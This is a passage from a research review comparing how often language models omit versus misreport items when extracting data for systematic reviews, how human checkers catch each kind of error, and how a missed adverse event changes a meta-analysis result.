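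Manzey and colleagues also found that seeing the aid fail early helped participants catch a later error. In the second experiment, the aid gave half of the participants one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only 2 of these 44 accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the other 44. In the longer sessions, those who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings on average, compared with 92.0% for the others, and they kept doing so even as their trust in the aid slowly recovered. Experiencing a failure seems to have changed behaviour more than Skitka's order to verify did, although the tasks differed and Manzey and colleagues measured only commission errors.

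### What could reverse the ranking

Neither kind of error is more common across all of these experiments, and the rates vary even within one task. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in one earlier life-support simulator experiment and 75% in another. Several features of the tasks could plausibly explain which error is more common in a given setting, but no experiment described here varied them one at a time to test this.

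One factor is how much effort a check takes. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, participants opened more than 90% of the readings they needed, but those with the most automated aid tended to skip a check if it required time-consuming interventions in the system. The same tendency should raise omission errors relative to commission errors in data extraction, where finding a missing item takes far more effort than looking up a value.

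In Skitka's simulator, a preference for acting may have raised commission errors. That preference should matter less in extraction, because a checker accepts a wrong value by leaving it alone. Checkers are also under less time pressure, but that should help them catch missing items at least as much as wrong values.

The total rates depend partly on how well people do without a machine. Skitka's unaided students missed 3% of the unannounced events, while Lyell and colleagues' unaided students missed 49.1% of the dangerous drugs. If adverse events buried in a supplement are more like the dangerous drugs than the unannounced events, people will leave many of them off the form with or without a machine.

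Feedback may matter most over a long project. In the life-support simulator, a warning light stayed red if someone ordered the wrong repair, so participants who accepted a bad diagnosis could find out. Checkers who correct a wrong value likewise learn that the machine produces wrong values, but if they overlook a missing subgroup, they may finish forty trials believing that the machine never leaves anything out. Given the evidence about early failures, this difference should make them more careful about displayed numbers but not about missing ones.

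A false "not reported" has the disadvantages of both wrong values and missing items. It is a definite statement, like the pilots' fire message, and disproving it takes as much searching as finding a missing item. If attention works as Parasuraman and Manzey describe, checkers should accept such entries more often than ordinary wrong values. They may also accept them more often than they overlook blank cells, because a blank cell doesn't imply that the search is finished.

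## How often machines leave items out and how often they get them wrong

In most tests that counted both kinds of error, language models left out more items than they got wrong. The difference was largest for trial outcomes. In a few tests, wrong values were at least as common as missing items, partly because of what the reviewers asked for and how they scored the answers.

These tests scored the machine's forms before anyone had corrected them, so they show what a checker would face. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (2025) instead scored forms that people had already checked.

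### Tests in which missing items were more common

The largest count comes from Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* They took 58 trial reports on hypertension, diabetes and orthopaedics from six published meta-analyses and gave them to GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3, all released between mid-2024 and early 2025. They built the reference standard by going back to the reports and extracting the measurements that the meta-analyses had used. Gemini then compared each entry with the reference standard and labelled it correct, missing or hallucinated. Two people labelled 900 entries without seeing Gemini's labels, and their labels matched Gemini's about 96% of the time.

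The models left out a field 19,470 times and gave a wrong value or unit 2,459 times. These totals combine three models and four ways of instructing them, so the same result could count as missing up to ten times. For statistical results, precision ranged from 81% to 95%, while recall ranged from 21% to 76%.

Oami and colleagues found a similar pattern for outcomes, but not for background details. In May and June 2024, they ran GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 36 studies of sepsis treatment, but the results weren't published until April 2026. In the first session with the original instructions, missing data made up at least 80% of each model's errors on outcomes such as mortality. For background details such as study design and eligibility criteria, Claude and Gemini gave more incorrect entries than missing ones. This may be because a model can nearly always find something to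 write about a study's design, but leaves the number of deaths blank if it can't find it.

*Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Elicit, a commercial tool for literature reviews, in July 2024. Each tool had to extract three items from each of 30 articles. Of GPT-4o's 90 answers, 11 were incomplete or absent and 3 contained wrong information. Elicit gave 6 incomplete answers and 4 with wrong information, and the difference between those two counts could easily be due to chance.

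*Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* tested a custom ChatGPT on 20 studies from two reviews. It was built with OpenAI's GPT Builder, which the study lists as version 3.5. It agreed with the human extractor on about 91% of fields in one review and 89% in the other, but on only 77.5% of the fields for statistical results. The paper doesn't count each type of error, but the most common was answering "not specified" when the article did give the information. When the custom ChatGPT entered a wrong value, it had usually taken it from another part of the article. For example, it gave the sample size at the start of a study as the size at follow-up.

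In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*, Cox, Osorio Mosquera and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on long COVID, mainly using o3-mini, which OpenAI released in early 2025. They classed 83 of the model's 164 mistakes as omissions and only 14 as inventions. These counts are limited evidence about extraction, because only 61 of the mistakes came from extracting data, and the rest came from selecting studies and judging their risk of bias. Cox and colleagues use "omission" to mean that the model overlooked relevant evidence, which could lead to a wrong yes-or-no answer rather than a blank. They also gave some mistakes more than one label.

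The model did worst on the time between infection and taking part in the study, which it got wrong for 14 of 33 articles, mostly by leaving it out. Articles label this interval differently, which shows how items go missing. One called it "days after infection sampled" and another "time from COVID-19 diagnosis". Adverse events also go by different names in different reports, so they probably cause the same problem.

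### Tests in which wrong values were as common or more common

*Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues, 2026) tested a language-model feature of the review software Nested Knowledge on studies of the economic burden of metastatic pancreatic cancer. One reviewer compared each of the feature's entries with a table that a separate team had made without AI. On average, 13.35% of entries were incorrect, 7.92% were missing and 5.28% were incomplete. Nested Knowledge has since changed the feature.

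Incorrect entries outnumbered missing ones, but missing and incomplete entries together came to 13.20%, almost the same share as incorrect entries. Error rates also varied widely by type of data. For costs, 25.37% of entries were incorrect, while for patient characteristics, 17.86% were missing and only 8.93% were incorrect. Oami and colleagues found missing data most dominant among outcomes, so the type of data doesn't reliably predict which error will be more common.

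Jensen, Danielsen and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, found more false answers than missing or incomplete ones. In May 2024, they uploaded 11 trial reports on exercise to prevent falls to GPT-4o and asked it 22 questions about each. Two people ran the whole set separately, which produced 484 answers. Of these, 25 contained false information and 12 lacked some or all of the requested information.

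The articles did not report 48 of the 242 items, and false information was more common for these than for the rest. (Jensen and colleagues give this share as 15.5%, but 48 of 242 is about 20%.) GPT-4o often supplied something plausible instead of answering that the information was absent. It sometimes did so even when the question first asked whether the study had collected such data.

When an article does not report an item, leaving it out of the form is correct, and the only possible error is to enter something. A test that includes many unreported items will therefore produce more false entries relative to missing ones. Helms Andersen and colleagues included only items that the articles did report, so neither tool could make this error. A review team that asks for many outcomes that trials may not report should expect more invented entries than a team that asks only for what nearly every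 trial reports.

The table gives the counts of missing and wrong items for each test in which they were counted separately. "Missing" includes incomplete entries, and "wrong" includes invented ones. The figures for Oami and colleagues come from the first session with the original instructions.

| Test | Model or tool | Missing | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Mathrani and Susnjak | Three models combined | 19,470 | 2,459 |
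| Oami and colleagues, outcomes | GPT-4o | 62 | 13 |
| | Claude 3 Sonnet | 26 | 3 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 136 | 6 |
| Oami and colleagues, background | GPT-4o | 46 | 23 |
| | Claude 3 Sonnet | 15 | 18 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13 | 37 |
| Helms Andersen and colleagues | GPT-4o | 11 | 3 |
| | Elicit | 6 | 4 |
| Wang-Silvanto and colleagues | Nested Knowledge | 13.20% | 13.35% |
| Jensen and colleagues | GPT-4o | 12 | 25 |

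All the models named in these tests date from early 2025 or before, including those in papers published in 2026. Their developers have since released much more capable models, which probably make fewer errors of both kinds, but we can't tell from these counts which kind has fallen faster. The planned trial of Claude Sonnet 4.6 should provide figures for a more recent model.

A single run is also an unreliable measure of a model's performance. Oami and colleagues repeated the whole extraction twice, at intervals of two to six weeks. Across the three sessions, the models gave consistent answers for only 45% to 66% of outcome data, depending on the model, so a result missing from one run might appear in another.

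### Fixed and open lists

A review team can give a model a fixed list of fields to fill in or an open request, such as "all adverse events". If the model misses an item, only the fixed list will show a blank or a false "not reported" in its place.

Most of the tests used fixed lists of items to extract. Jensen and colleagues used 22 set questions, Cox and colleagues used 23 fields, and Oami and colleagues used 14 background fields plus outcomes chosen for each clinical question. So we can learn little from their results about how often a model leaves out a whole row.

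The benchmark by Li, Mathrani and Susnjak comes closer to an open list. Its basic instructions requested outcomes without naming the ones each meta-analysis needed, while its customised instructions named them, for example bone density at the hip and spine. With the customised instructions, recall for statistical results rose from 44.5% to 76.0% for Gemini, from 38.9% to 69.7% for Grok and from 21.4% to 38.1% for GPT-4o mini. The customised instructions also told the model to assume expertise in the field, but naming the outcomes probably accounted for most of the improvement.

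These figures give a rough estimate of how many results Gemini leaves out and how many it gets wrong. Suppose the reviewers need 100 statistical results and each wrong value replaces one of them. With the basic instructions, Gemini would get about 45 right and 4 wrong, and would leave out 51. With the customised instructions, it would get about 76 right and 4 wrong, and would leave out 20. The customised instructions reduced the number of missing results by more than half but hardly changed the number of wrong values.

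The rate of missing items therefore depends heavily on how fully the instructions list what the review wants. Some of the items that Gemini left out under the basic instructions were results that those instructions didn't identify as needed. They still count as missing, since the review cannot use them. Naming outcomes in the instructions can't help with an adverse event that nobody on the team expected.

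### Gaps in the reference standard and partly correct answers

The human extractions used for scoring also contain errors. In the test of the custom ChatGPT, the model was right and the human extractor wrong in 14 fields of one review and 4 of the other. When Oami and colleagues found such discrepancies, they went back to the articles and corrected their reference standard, but comparing the two extractions can't reveal a result that both missed.

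A reference standard can also be narrow by design. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak included in theirs only the measurements that the six meta-analyses had used. A model could leave out every other outcome and subgroup result in the 58 reports without losing recall.

In *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues compared Elicit with human reviewers on randomised trials and found that Elicit extracted more information in 29.3% of cases. Some of the extra information may have been useless detail, and some may have been items that the human reviewer overlooked. Comparing Elicit's output with the human's form alone isn't enough to tell which is which.

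About half of the entries in that comparison were "partially equal" or "deviating". A partially equal entry might lack an essential number or merely have less detail. Other tests have scoring rules that hide missing parts more completely:

- Oami and colleagues classed a background entry as having no error if it correctly gave about 80% or more of the information. An entry that left out one of five eligibility criteria could therefore pass.
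- Helms Andersen and colleagues counted an answer with one missing data point as correct, because the human extractor would already have that data point. Elicit's recall was 92% under this rule. If only complete answers had counted, it would have been 89%, and GPT-4o's would have fallen from 89% to 84%.
- Jensen and colleagues put any answer with false information in the "false" category, even if it also lacked something.
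- Li, Mathrani and Susnjak had a small category called "overgeneralised", which they treated as a form of hallucination. One of their examples is an entry that left "living independently" out of a trial's inclusion criteria, which is really a missing part.

Most of these rules make missing information look rarer than it was. Helms Andersen and colleagues' rule is reasonable for a machine that works alongside a human extractor, but it would be risky for one that fills in the only form, because nobody else would have recorded the missing data point.

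### What precision and hallucination rates leave out

Precision does not measure how many items a model leaves out, but omissions can still raise or lower it. A model that gets nine items right and one wrong has a precision of 90%. Leaving out one of the correct items would lower its precision to 89%, while leaving out the wrong one would raise it to 100%.

Companies that sell extraction tools often publish accuracy figures that don't count missing items. Elicit reports 99.4% accuracy in an evaluation by the German organisation VDI/VDE, based on 1,502 correct extractions and 9 incorrect ones. This figure is precision (1,502 divided by 1,511), so it would be the same if the tool had also left out 500 items.

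In a separate announcement, Elicit cites a randomised non-inferiority trial, a design that tests whether a new method is worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. According to the company, its tool matched experienced human reviewers and had a hallucination rate of 1.0% across 5,100 data points (about 51 data points). Elicit does not name the people who ran the trial. It also gives no omission rate, so readers cannot tell whether the tool was as complete as the reviewers.

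The same announcement claims 96% accuracy for extracting methods, participants and interventions, but gives no accuracy figure for outcomes, which were harder to extract in several of the tests above. In the test by Helms Andersen and colleagues, Elicit gave complete and correct answers for study design in all 30 articles, but for the review's main outcome in only 22. Of the other 8 answers, 4 were incomplete and 4 contained wrong information.

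Elicit cites one result about missing items. In a preprint from August 2024, a team led by Scott Spillias at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared Elicit's tool with people extracting data for a review of fisheries management. The team reported almost no false negatives, which Elicit takes to mean that its tool missed no key information. The result is encouraging, but it offers little guidance on adverse events or subgroup results because the review was not about clinical trials.

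### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Kitchenham and colleagues recommend another measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), for screening, the stage at which reviewers decide which studies to include. Most studies that a search finds are irrelevant, so a tool could reject every study and still have high accuracy. The MCC uses all four possible results: relevant studies that the tool includes (true positives, TP) or rejects (false negatives, FN), and irrelevant studies that it includes (false positives, FP) or rejects (true negatives, TN).

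MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The result lies between −1 and 1, and a tool that does no better than chance scores about 0.

Applying this to data extraction requires counting true negatives, which are items that the trial's report does not give and the machine correctly does not enter. With a fixed list of items, each correct "not reported" is a true negative. True negatives can't be counted for an open list of adverse events, because the trial's report leaves out thousands of conceivable events and nobody can say how many of them the machine should get credit for not listing.

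The coefficient depends heavily on the number of true negatives chosen. In the earlier example of recall, the machine got 14 of 20 wanted items right, got 2 wrong and left out 4. Each wrong value counts as both a false positive and a false negative, because the form contains an incorrect value and lacks the correct one. There are therefore 14 true positives, 2 false positives and 6 false negatives. For this same form, the coefficient is −0.19 with no true negatives, 0.52 with 10 and 0.75 with 100, and it approaches 0.78 as the number grows.

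Helms Andersen and colleagues point out that their data contained no true negatives, because every item they asked for was in the article. Without true negatives, the coefficient can never be positive, however well the tool performs. Precision and recall avoid the problem because neither uses true negatives.

The coefficient also gives false positives and false negatives equal weight. For screening, Kitchenham and colleagues recommend adding a weighted version that penalises missed studies more, because reviewers can remove a wrongly included study later but may never see one that the tool rejected. Part of this argument applies to extraction, since a checker can look up a displayed value but nothing prompts them to search for a missing one. But if the checker accepts a wrong value, it goes straight into the meta-analysis, whereas a wrongly included study still has to pass later stages of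 the review.

The right weight for a missing item depends on how often checkers notice the omission and how much it changes the result, and both will vary between reviews. Kitchenham and colleagues ask evaluators of screening tools to publish all four counts. Evaluators of extraction tools could similarly report missing, incomplete, wrong and invented entries separately, so that each review team could apply its own weights.

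## Whether checkers overlook missing items more than wrong values

How often a checker notices a missing item depends first on whether anything leads them to the passage that contains it. Someone checking from the form takes each entry in turn, searches the trial's report for its label, and compares the entry with the passage they find. In the earlier example, where the form shows 16 of the 20 wanted items, the checker does this 16 times. Nothing on the form prompts them to search for the four missing items, so the work seems finished after the sixteenth entry.

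This is the main reason to expect people to overlook missing items more than wrong values. The argument is good, but it is based on how the task is laid out, and the few studies that have counted what people catch don't clearly support it.

### Three steps to finding a missing item

To find a missing item, a checker has to read the passage that contains it, recognise it as something the review wants, and compare it with the form. Call the probability of reading the passage r. Let n be the probability that someone who has read it recognises the item as wanted, and c the probability that someone who has recognised it then sees that the form lacks it. The probability of finding the item, d, is

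d = r × n × c

As an invented example, suppose a checker reads 40% of the relevant passages, recognises 80% of the wanted items in them, and compares 80% of those with the form. Then d = 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.26, so the checker would find about one missing item in four. If the same checker looks up 95% of the displayed entries and notices 70% of the mismatches, they would find about two wrong values in three (0.95 × 0.7 = 0.67).

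Most of the gap arises because checkers don't always read the relevant passage. If they read every relevant passage but did no better at recognition or comparison, they would catch 64% of missing items instead of 26%. Perfect recognition alone, or perfect comparison alone, would raise the rate to only 32%.

A checker who isn't looking for missing items will still read some of the passages that contain them, because looking up one number means seeing the numbers around it. In the example trial, the subgroup result by age may be in the same table as the primary outcome, so the checker could come across it by accident. The serious bleeding figures are in the supplement, and because the model took nothing from it, no entry on the form gives the checker a reason to open it. If r is 0.1 for those figures and the other two probabilities stay the same, the chance of finding them is about 6%. When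 a machine skips a whole table or file, its entries will lead the checker back to the parts of the report it covered.

Checkers have more than one chance to come across a result that appears in several places. With two independent chances of 40% each, r becomes 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, and the probability of finding the item rises from 26% to 41%. Trial reports often repeat the primary outcome in the abstract, the text and a table, while a rare adverse event may appear in only one line. So the items checkers come across most easily are probably the ones machines seldom miss.

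A neighbouring field provides some evidence on n. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a program that looks for omissions in AI-written summaries of hospital stays. Two board-certified clinicians separately judged its ten highest-ranked candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries. The program had already found each fact and noted its absence, so the clinicians had to decide whether it belonged in the summary. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.64 candidates per summary, but both confirmed only 2.84. For a competing method that used a language model as a judge, the averages were 3.32 and 0.68.

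These averages give a crude estimate of how often a clinician recognises a real omission. If each clinician did so independently with probability n, both would confirm n/(2 − n) of the omissions that at least one confirmed. That makes n about 0.67 for the first set of candidates and 0.34 for the second. The true figures could be higher, because one clinician may have confirmed some trivial candidates that the other rightly rejected. Reviewers with a specific plan should also do better, because a checker has less to decide when looking for "serious bleeding" than for "clinically relevant harms".

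The last step, comparison, can fail when the form contains a similar item. A checker who reads about serious bleeding and remembers a row for "other serious adverse events" may assume the row covers it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* examined this problem in clinical notes, where 32% of the facts it mapped appeared in more than one place. Removing the main statement of such a fact still leaves a mention elsewhere. The paper found no published figure for how often people notice that the main statement is missing.

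Multiplying averages can also give too low a result when the same people are careful at every step. Suppose half of all checkers have a 90% chance of success at each step and the other half have a 30% chance. The average at each step is 60%, and multiplying the three averages gives 22%. But the careful half would find 73% of missing items and the careless half 3%, an average of 38%. Since neither half is close to that average, it would be a poor guide to how well a review team's own checker performs.

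The formula fits best when the machine never created the row. If the machine created the row but left a cell blank or wrongly entered "not reported", the label makes the second and third steps easy, and catching the error depends mainly on how thoroughly the checker searches the report.

### How hard each check is

Some new software makes displayed values much easier to check. *ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts values from articles and supports them with quotations and page numbers. The system labels a field "verified" if it finds at least one of the quotations in the article. Xue and colleagues point out that finding a quotation doesn't establish that it supports the value, or that a field with several values has all of them. If an article names four ways a disease spreads and the system lists two, one matching quotation is enough for the label.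 A checker could easily take "verified" to mean that the list is complete.

The quotations might also help checkers find missing items, since checkers who spend less time looking up values have more time to read the rest of the report. But they may not use the time that way.

Research on automation bias, the tendency to defer to machines, suggests that the difficulty of a check matters. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed studies from health care and other fields. They found the bias even in people with a single task, although the prevailing view had linked it to having several tasks at once. It typically occurred in single-task studies when people were diagnosing a problem rather than monitoring a display and when the machine's output was complicated to verify. They suggest reducing the mental effort a task demands.

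Someone checking an extraction form fits this description fairly well. They have one task, but verifying the form can mean reading a long article and several supplements. The review offers only limited support for the argument about missing items, though. Lyell and Coiera describe the research as fragmented, and few of the studies reported whether people using the machine differed significantly from a control group.

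Their finding also supports the usual claim only where the missing item is harder to verify than the wrong value. To catch the standard error entered as a standard deviation in the example trial, the checker has to read the column heading or a footnote, or notice that the spread is implausibly small. Suppose a thorough checker reads 95% of the article but notices only 30% of such mislabelled numbers. With n and c still at 0.8, the checker would find 61% of the missing items that appear in the article, about twice the rate for the wrong values. If a team's machine makes many errors of this kind, its checkers could overlook wrong values more often than missing items.

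Psychologists have found that, even in simple tasks, people and other animals learn a rule more easily when the cue is the presence of a feature than when it is the feature's absence. They call this the feature-positive effect. It is only an analogy here, because learning to sort patterns is very different from checking a trial report.

*For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations, concludes from simulation studies that omissions may be particularly hard to identify because the reader has to recognise what is absent. The review also reports that human editing reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures combine all significant errors, so they don't show whether editing helped less with omissions. Doctors who edit such notes have also often just spoken to the patient and may remember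 what the software left out, whereas a checker who has never read the trial's report has no such memory.

### What remains after checking

In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner and colleagues ran a large test of people checking a language model's output within six ongoing systematic reviews. They compared two teams that extracted 9,341 data items from the same 63 studies. One team had a person extract the data and another person check it, while the other had Claude extract the data and a person check it. The study used Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old versions.

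Both teams were asked to check for completeness as well as accuracy, according to Gartlehner (2024), *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, a set of lecture slides about the project. Independent adjudicators, who did not know which team had produced which form, then compared the two forms and went back to the articles wherever the forms differed.

| After checking | Claude and a person | Two people |
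|---|---|---|
| Recall | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Precision | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Items with an error | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Items with a major error | 2.5% | 2.7% |

(The preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, gives 98.9% as the precision of the team with Claude, which in the journal version is the figure for the human-only team.)

Missed items were the most common error on both teams, and precision was high while recall was lower. At first sight, both findings support the claim that checkers overlook missing items. Even after a person had checked for completeness, more than one in ten of the items that the team should have extracted were missing from the form or recorded incorrectly.

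But the precision figure may be a poor measure of wrong values. If the study used the standard formulas for all 9,341 items, its percentages imply roughly 790 false negatives and 50 false positives for the team with Claude. If Gartlehner and colleagues counted wrong values as false negatives, as *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* plans to, the 790 would include both wrong values and missing items, and the 50 would be items the team entered that the article did not report. The published abstract ranks missed items first among the errors but doesn't give the number of each type.

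The adjudicators' method probably also hid more missing items than wrong values. It could not reveal a result that both teams overlooked. If both teams copied a number wrongly, though, they would often write down different numbers, and the adjudicators would notice the difference. So the real share of missing items could be higher than the study found.

### Why the remaining errors can't settle it

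Even with an exact count of the remaining errors, we could not tell which kind checkers are more likely to overlook. Suppose a machine leaves out 12 items and gets 3 wrong. If a checker catches half of each, 6 missing items and 1.5 wrong values remain on average. Missing items still outnumber wrong values four to one, although the checker is equally good at finding both. The table adds two other checkers who start with the same form.

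| The checker catches | Missing items left | Wrong values left |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each | 6 | 1.5 |
| Two-thirds of the missing items, no wrong values | 4 | 3 |
| A quarter of the missing items, 80% of the wrong values | 9 | 0.6 |

All three checkers leave more missing items than wrong values in the finished forms, including the one who catches no wrong values. Someone who saw only those forms could truthfully report each time that missing items were the most common error.

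In general, the ratio of missing items to wrong values after checking is

(M / W) × (1 − d) / (1 − w)

Here M and W are the numbers of missing items and wrong values before checking, and d and w are the shares of each that the checker catches. To tell whether d is lower than w, we need the ratio of missing items to wrong values on the same forms before and after checking.

Models can leave out far more fields than they fill in incorrectly. In the benchmark by Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, the models' unchecked output had 19,470 missing fields and 2,296 incorrect values, a ratio of about eight to one. A checker who corrected none of the wrong values would have to fill in more than 88% of the missing fields before wrong values became the more common error.

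Gartlehner's slides include a smaller test of Claude 2's output before any checking. The model extracted 16 items from each of ten reports of drug trials. The articles contained 157 of these 160 items, and the model got 151 of them right. It missed four, made a rounding error in one, and gave wrong and partly invented data for a treatment group in another. Missing items were therefore already the most common error before checking.

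Recall was 96.2% in the unchecked test and 89.4% on the checked forms, but this difference doesn't measure the effect of checking. Recall was probably lower in the six reviews because their items were harder to extract. The slides describe the ten trials in the test as well reported and well written, and the interim results show that error rates varied with the subject. For the team with Claude, 5.5% of the checked items contained errors in a review of programmes to prevent mental disorders in children and adolescents, compared with 13.6% in a review of care for bereaved people. The two teams differed much less within each review than the two reviews differed from each other.

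Missed items were also the most common error for the human-only team, which had no machine to defer to. A high share of missing items on a checked form is therefore no evidence of automation bias in particular. People also leave things out when they work alone. *LLM Judges* used language models to compare one public collection of clinician-written notes with the recorded consultations, and found that missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies, although some of these omissions may have been sensible decisions to keep a note short. The human-only team's result doesn't refute the argument about the layout of the task, because the second person on that team also started with a completed form.

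If anything, Claude made the forms more complete. Recall was 2.9 percentage points higher on the team with Claude, and the two teams' confidence intervals do not overlap. Claude may still have caused some omissions that the human-only team would not have made, but it prevented more than it caused. It also saved a median of 41 minutes per study, so the higher recall did not come from working longer on each report.

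### Physicians who caught both kinds about equally

When researchers plant the errors, they know the starting ratio. Biro and colleagues (2025) had physicians review AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that the physicians caught omissions and factual errors at roughly the same rate, about a quarter to a third of each.

This is the most direct evidence against the claim. The invented values for the three steps put the chance of catching a missing item at 26%, which happens to fall within that range. But the physicians caught displayed errors far less often than the argument from layout would lead one to expect, and far less often than the 67% in the invented example.

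This may be because the physicians did not check the drafts against the patients' records. An extraction form has separate entries that a checker can look up one at a time. A draft message is continuous prose that can read well even with a false statement in it, so a busy doctor could approve it without opening the record. If that is what happened, checkers who do look up every entry should catch more wrong values than these physicians did, and they would again overlook missing items more often than wrong values.

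The omissions in the patient messages may also have been easier to notice than those on an extraction form. Any reader can check whether a reply answers the patient's question, and a doctor knows what advice it should contain. Someone checking an extraction form usually doesn't know which adverse events to expect a trial to report. For both reasons, the two rates could be closer together in patient messages than in data extraction.

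The two rates are also only roughly similar. They could be a quarter for one kind of error and a third for the other, and a difference of that size could matter over forty trials. It would still be much smaller than the difference people usually assume.

Even if checkers overlooked missing items and wrong values at the same rate, a review team would have good reason to spend most of its effort on missing items, because the machine produces more of them. If a checker caught a third of each in the form with 12 missing items and 3 wrong values, 8 missing items and 2 wrong values would remain.

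### Other counts of what people catch

*LLM Judges* collects the other published figures it could find for human checkers. None comes from data extraction, and they measure different things.

*CARE* (2026) tested a tool that flags possible omissions and unsupported sentences in AI-written medical summaries. Three clinicians read each source document and its summary, highlighted important sentences whose content the summary left out, and edited the summary. They saw the tool's flags for only some of the documents. According to *LLM Judges*, clinicians in this study who had the source alongside the summary found 50.4% of the omissions. *CARE* reports that clinicians removed or rewrote 56% of the unsupported sentences when they saw the flags.

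The two percentages are close, as they were for the physicians, but three clinicians are too few to rely on, and the flags may have raised the 56%. *LLM Judges* calls the 50.4% an optimistic upper bound. One reason to agree is that the clinicians were explicitly asked to highlight missing content and had a source to read from beginning to end. Someone checking from the form has neither that instruction nor such a source.

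Shen and colleagues (2026) tested twelve radiologists on reports with missing words. Each radiologist caught between 42% and 92% of the omissions, with an average of 61.8%. A reader could detect these gaps from the report alone, which makes them easier to catch than a missing outcome. The nearest equivalent in data extraction is a mean without its standard deviation, because anyone who knows the two belong together can see that one is missing. Even with gaps this visible, the best reader caught more than twice as many as the worst, so any experiment that gives missing items to one group of checkers and wrong values to another will need many people in each group.

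In MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts in which some contain one incorrect statement, two physicians judged whether each text had an error and were right 81% and 69% of the time. Comparing these figures with the radiologists' 61.8% doesn't show that people are better at spotting wrong statements, because the physicians' accuracy includes error-free texts they judged correctly, not just the errors they caught. The physicians also had no source document to compare the text with.

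Language models that judge clinical notes have much more trouble detecting omissions than false statements, but the figures for people show no comparable gap.

### The missing count in data extraction

No published study of data extraction appears to have counted both the missing items and the wrong values that checkers caught on the same forms. Many people who work in the field assume that checkers overlook omissions, but *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, the orthopaedic study, assumes that checkers can easily fill them in.

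In a 2026 commentary, *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, the psychologist Brooke Macnamara argues that only experiments can determine whether people who extract data with AI defer to it too much. She suspects that even a tool that highlights key passages could make researchers neglect the rest of an article, and that a tool that extracts the data for them takes them further from the source.

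She wants researchers to measure several problems, including the "illusion of exploratory breadth", the belief that one has considered everything when one has considered only what the AI presented. Her example is a model that works from the article's PDF alone. A careful analyst would also read the supplement, follow links to data and preregistrations, and compare other versions of the paper, but a checker who sees the finished form may think someone has already done this. In the formula, the checker's r would be low, but the checker would believe it was high.

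Macnamara cites research finding that people with more expertise in a subject tend to rely less on automated advice, which is encouraging if experienced reviewers do the checking. But Macnamara also cites some research finding that people rely more on an algorithm when they feel more responsible for the outcome, so telling checkers that they are responsible for the final data, as most guidance does, may not make them search harder.

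There is indirect evidence that wrong values get past careful people in data extraction. The reference standard in the small test of Claude 2 was what Gartlehner calls an enhanced manual extraction. Claude's output exposed 21 minor errors among the standard's 160 items, including a standard deviation of 1.1 where the correct figure was 11.1. Anyone looking at the form could have seen this number and compared it with the article in seconds. The slides don't show how many wrong values the researchers had already caught, so the 21 errors can't be turned into a detection rate, but they are a reason to doubt that people reliably catch visible errors.

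The planned test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 could supply part of the missing count. Its main results will again come from forms that a person has already checked, and its protocol classifies errors by severity, not as missing items or wrong values. But the team will also keep Claude's unchecked output to see whether the model can correct its own errors. Anyone with both versions of the forms could count how many missing items and how many wrong values the checker corrected. The count would still leave out any item that neither the checker nor the human-only team noticed.

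## What a missing outcome, subgroup or adverse event does to a synthesis

A missing item matters to a synthesis if putting it back would change the result. We can calculate that change for the serious bleeding figures in the example trial by pooling them with those from other trials. Suppose the review includes three more trials of the same drug, also with 500 patients per arm, and the machine extracted their bleeding figures correctly.

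| Trial | Patients with serious bleeding, drug | Patients with serious bleeding, control | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 1.25 (0.50 to 3.14) | 22% |
| B | 9 | 9 | 1.00 (0.40 to 2.50) | 24% |
| C | 11 | 8 | 1.38 (0.56 to 3.39) | 22% |
| Example trial | 30 | 12 | 2.50 (1.29 to 4.83) | 32% |

The risk ratio is the risk of bleeding on the drug divided by the risk on control, so a ratio above 1 means more bleeding on the drug. To combine the four ratios, reviewers could use the Mantel-Haenszel method, which copes better with rare events than the most common alternative, according to Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*. The formula is

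RR = Σ(a × n₂ / N) / Σ(c × n₁ / N)

Here a and c are the numbers of patients with the event on the drug and on control, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of patients in the two arms, and N is the number in the whole trial. Each trial's weight is c × n₁ / N. Because every arm in this example has 500 patients, the fractions n₁ / N and n₂ / N cancel, and the pooled ratio is the total number of patients with the event on the drug divided by the total on control.

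With all four trials, the pooled ratio is 60/37 = 1.62, with a 95% interval of about 1.08 to 2.43. The whole interval is above 1, so the review would conclude that the drug increases serious bleeding. Without the example trial's supplement, the pooled ratio is 30/25 = 1.20, with an interval of about 0.71 to 2.03, which includes 1, so the review would report no clear difference. The estimated harm falls from 11.5 to 3.3 extra patients with serious bleeding per 1,000 treated.

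### What the forest plot reveals

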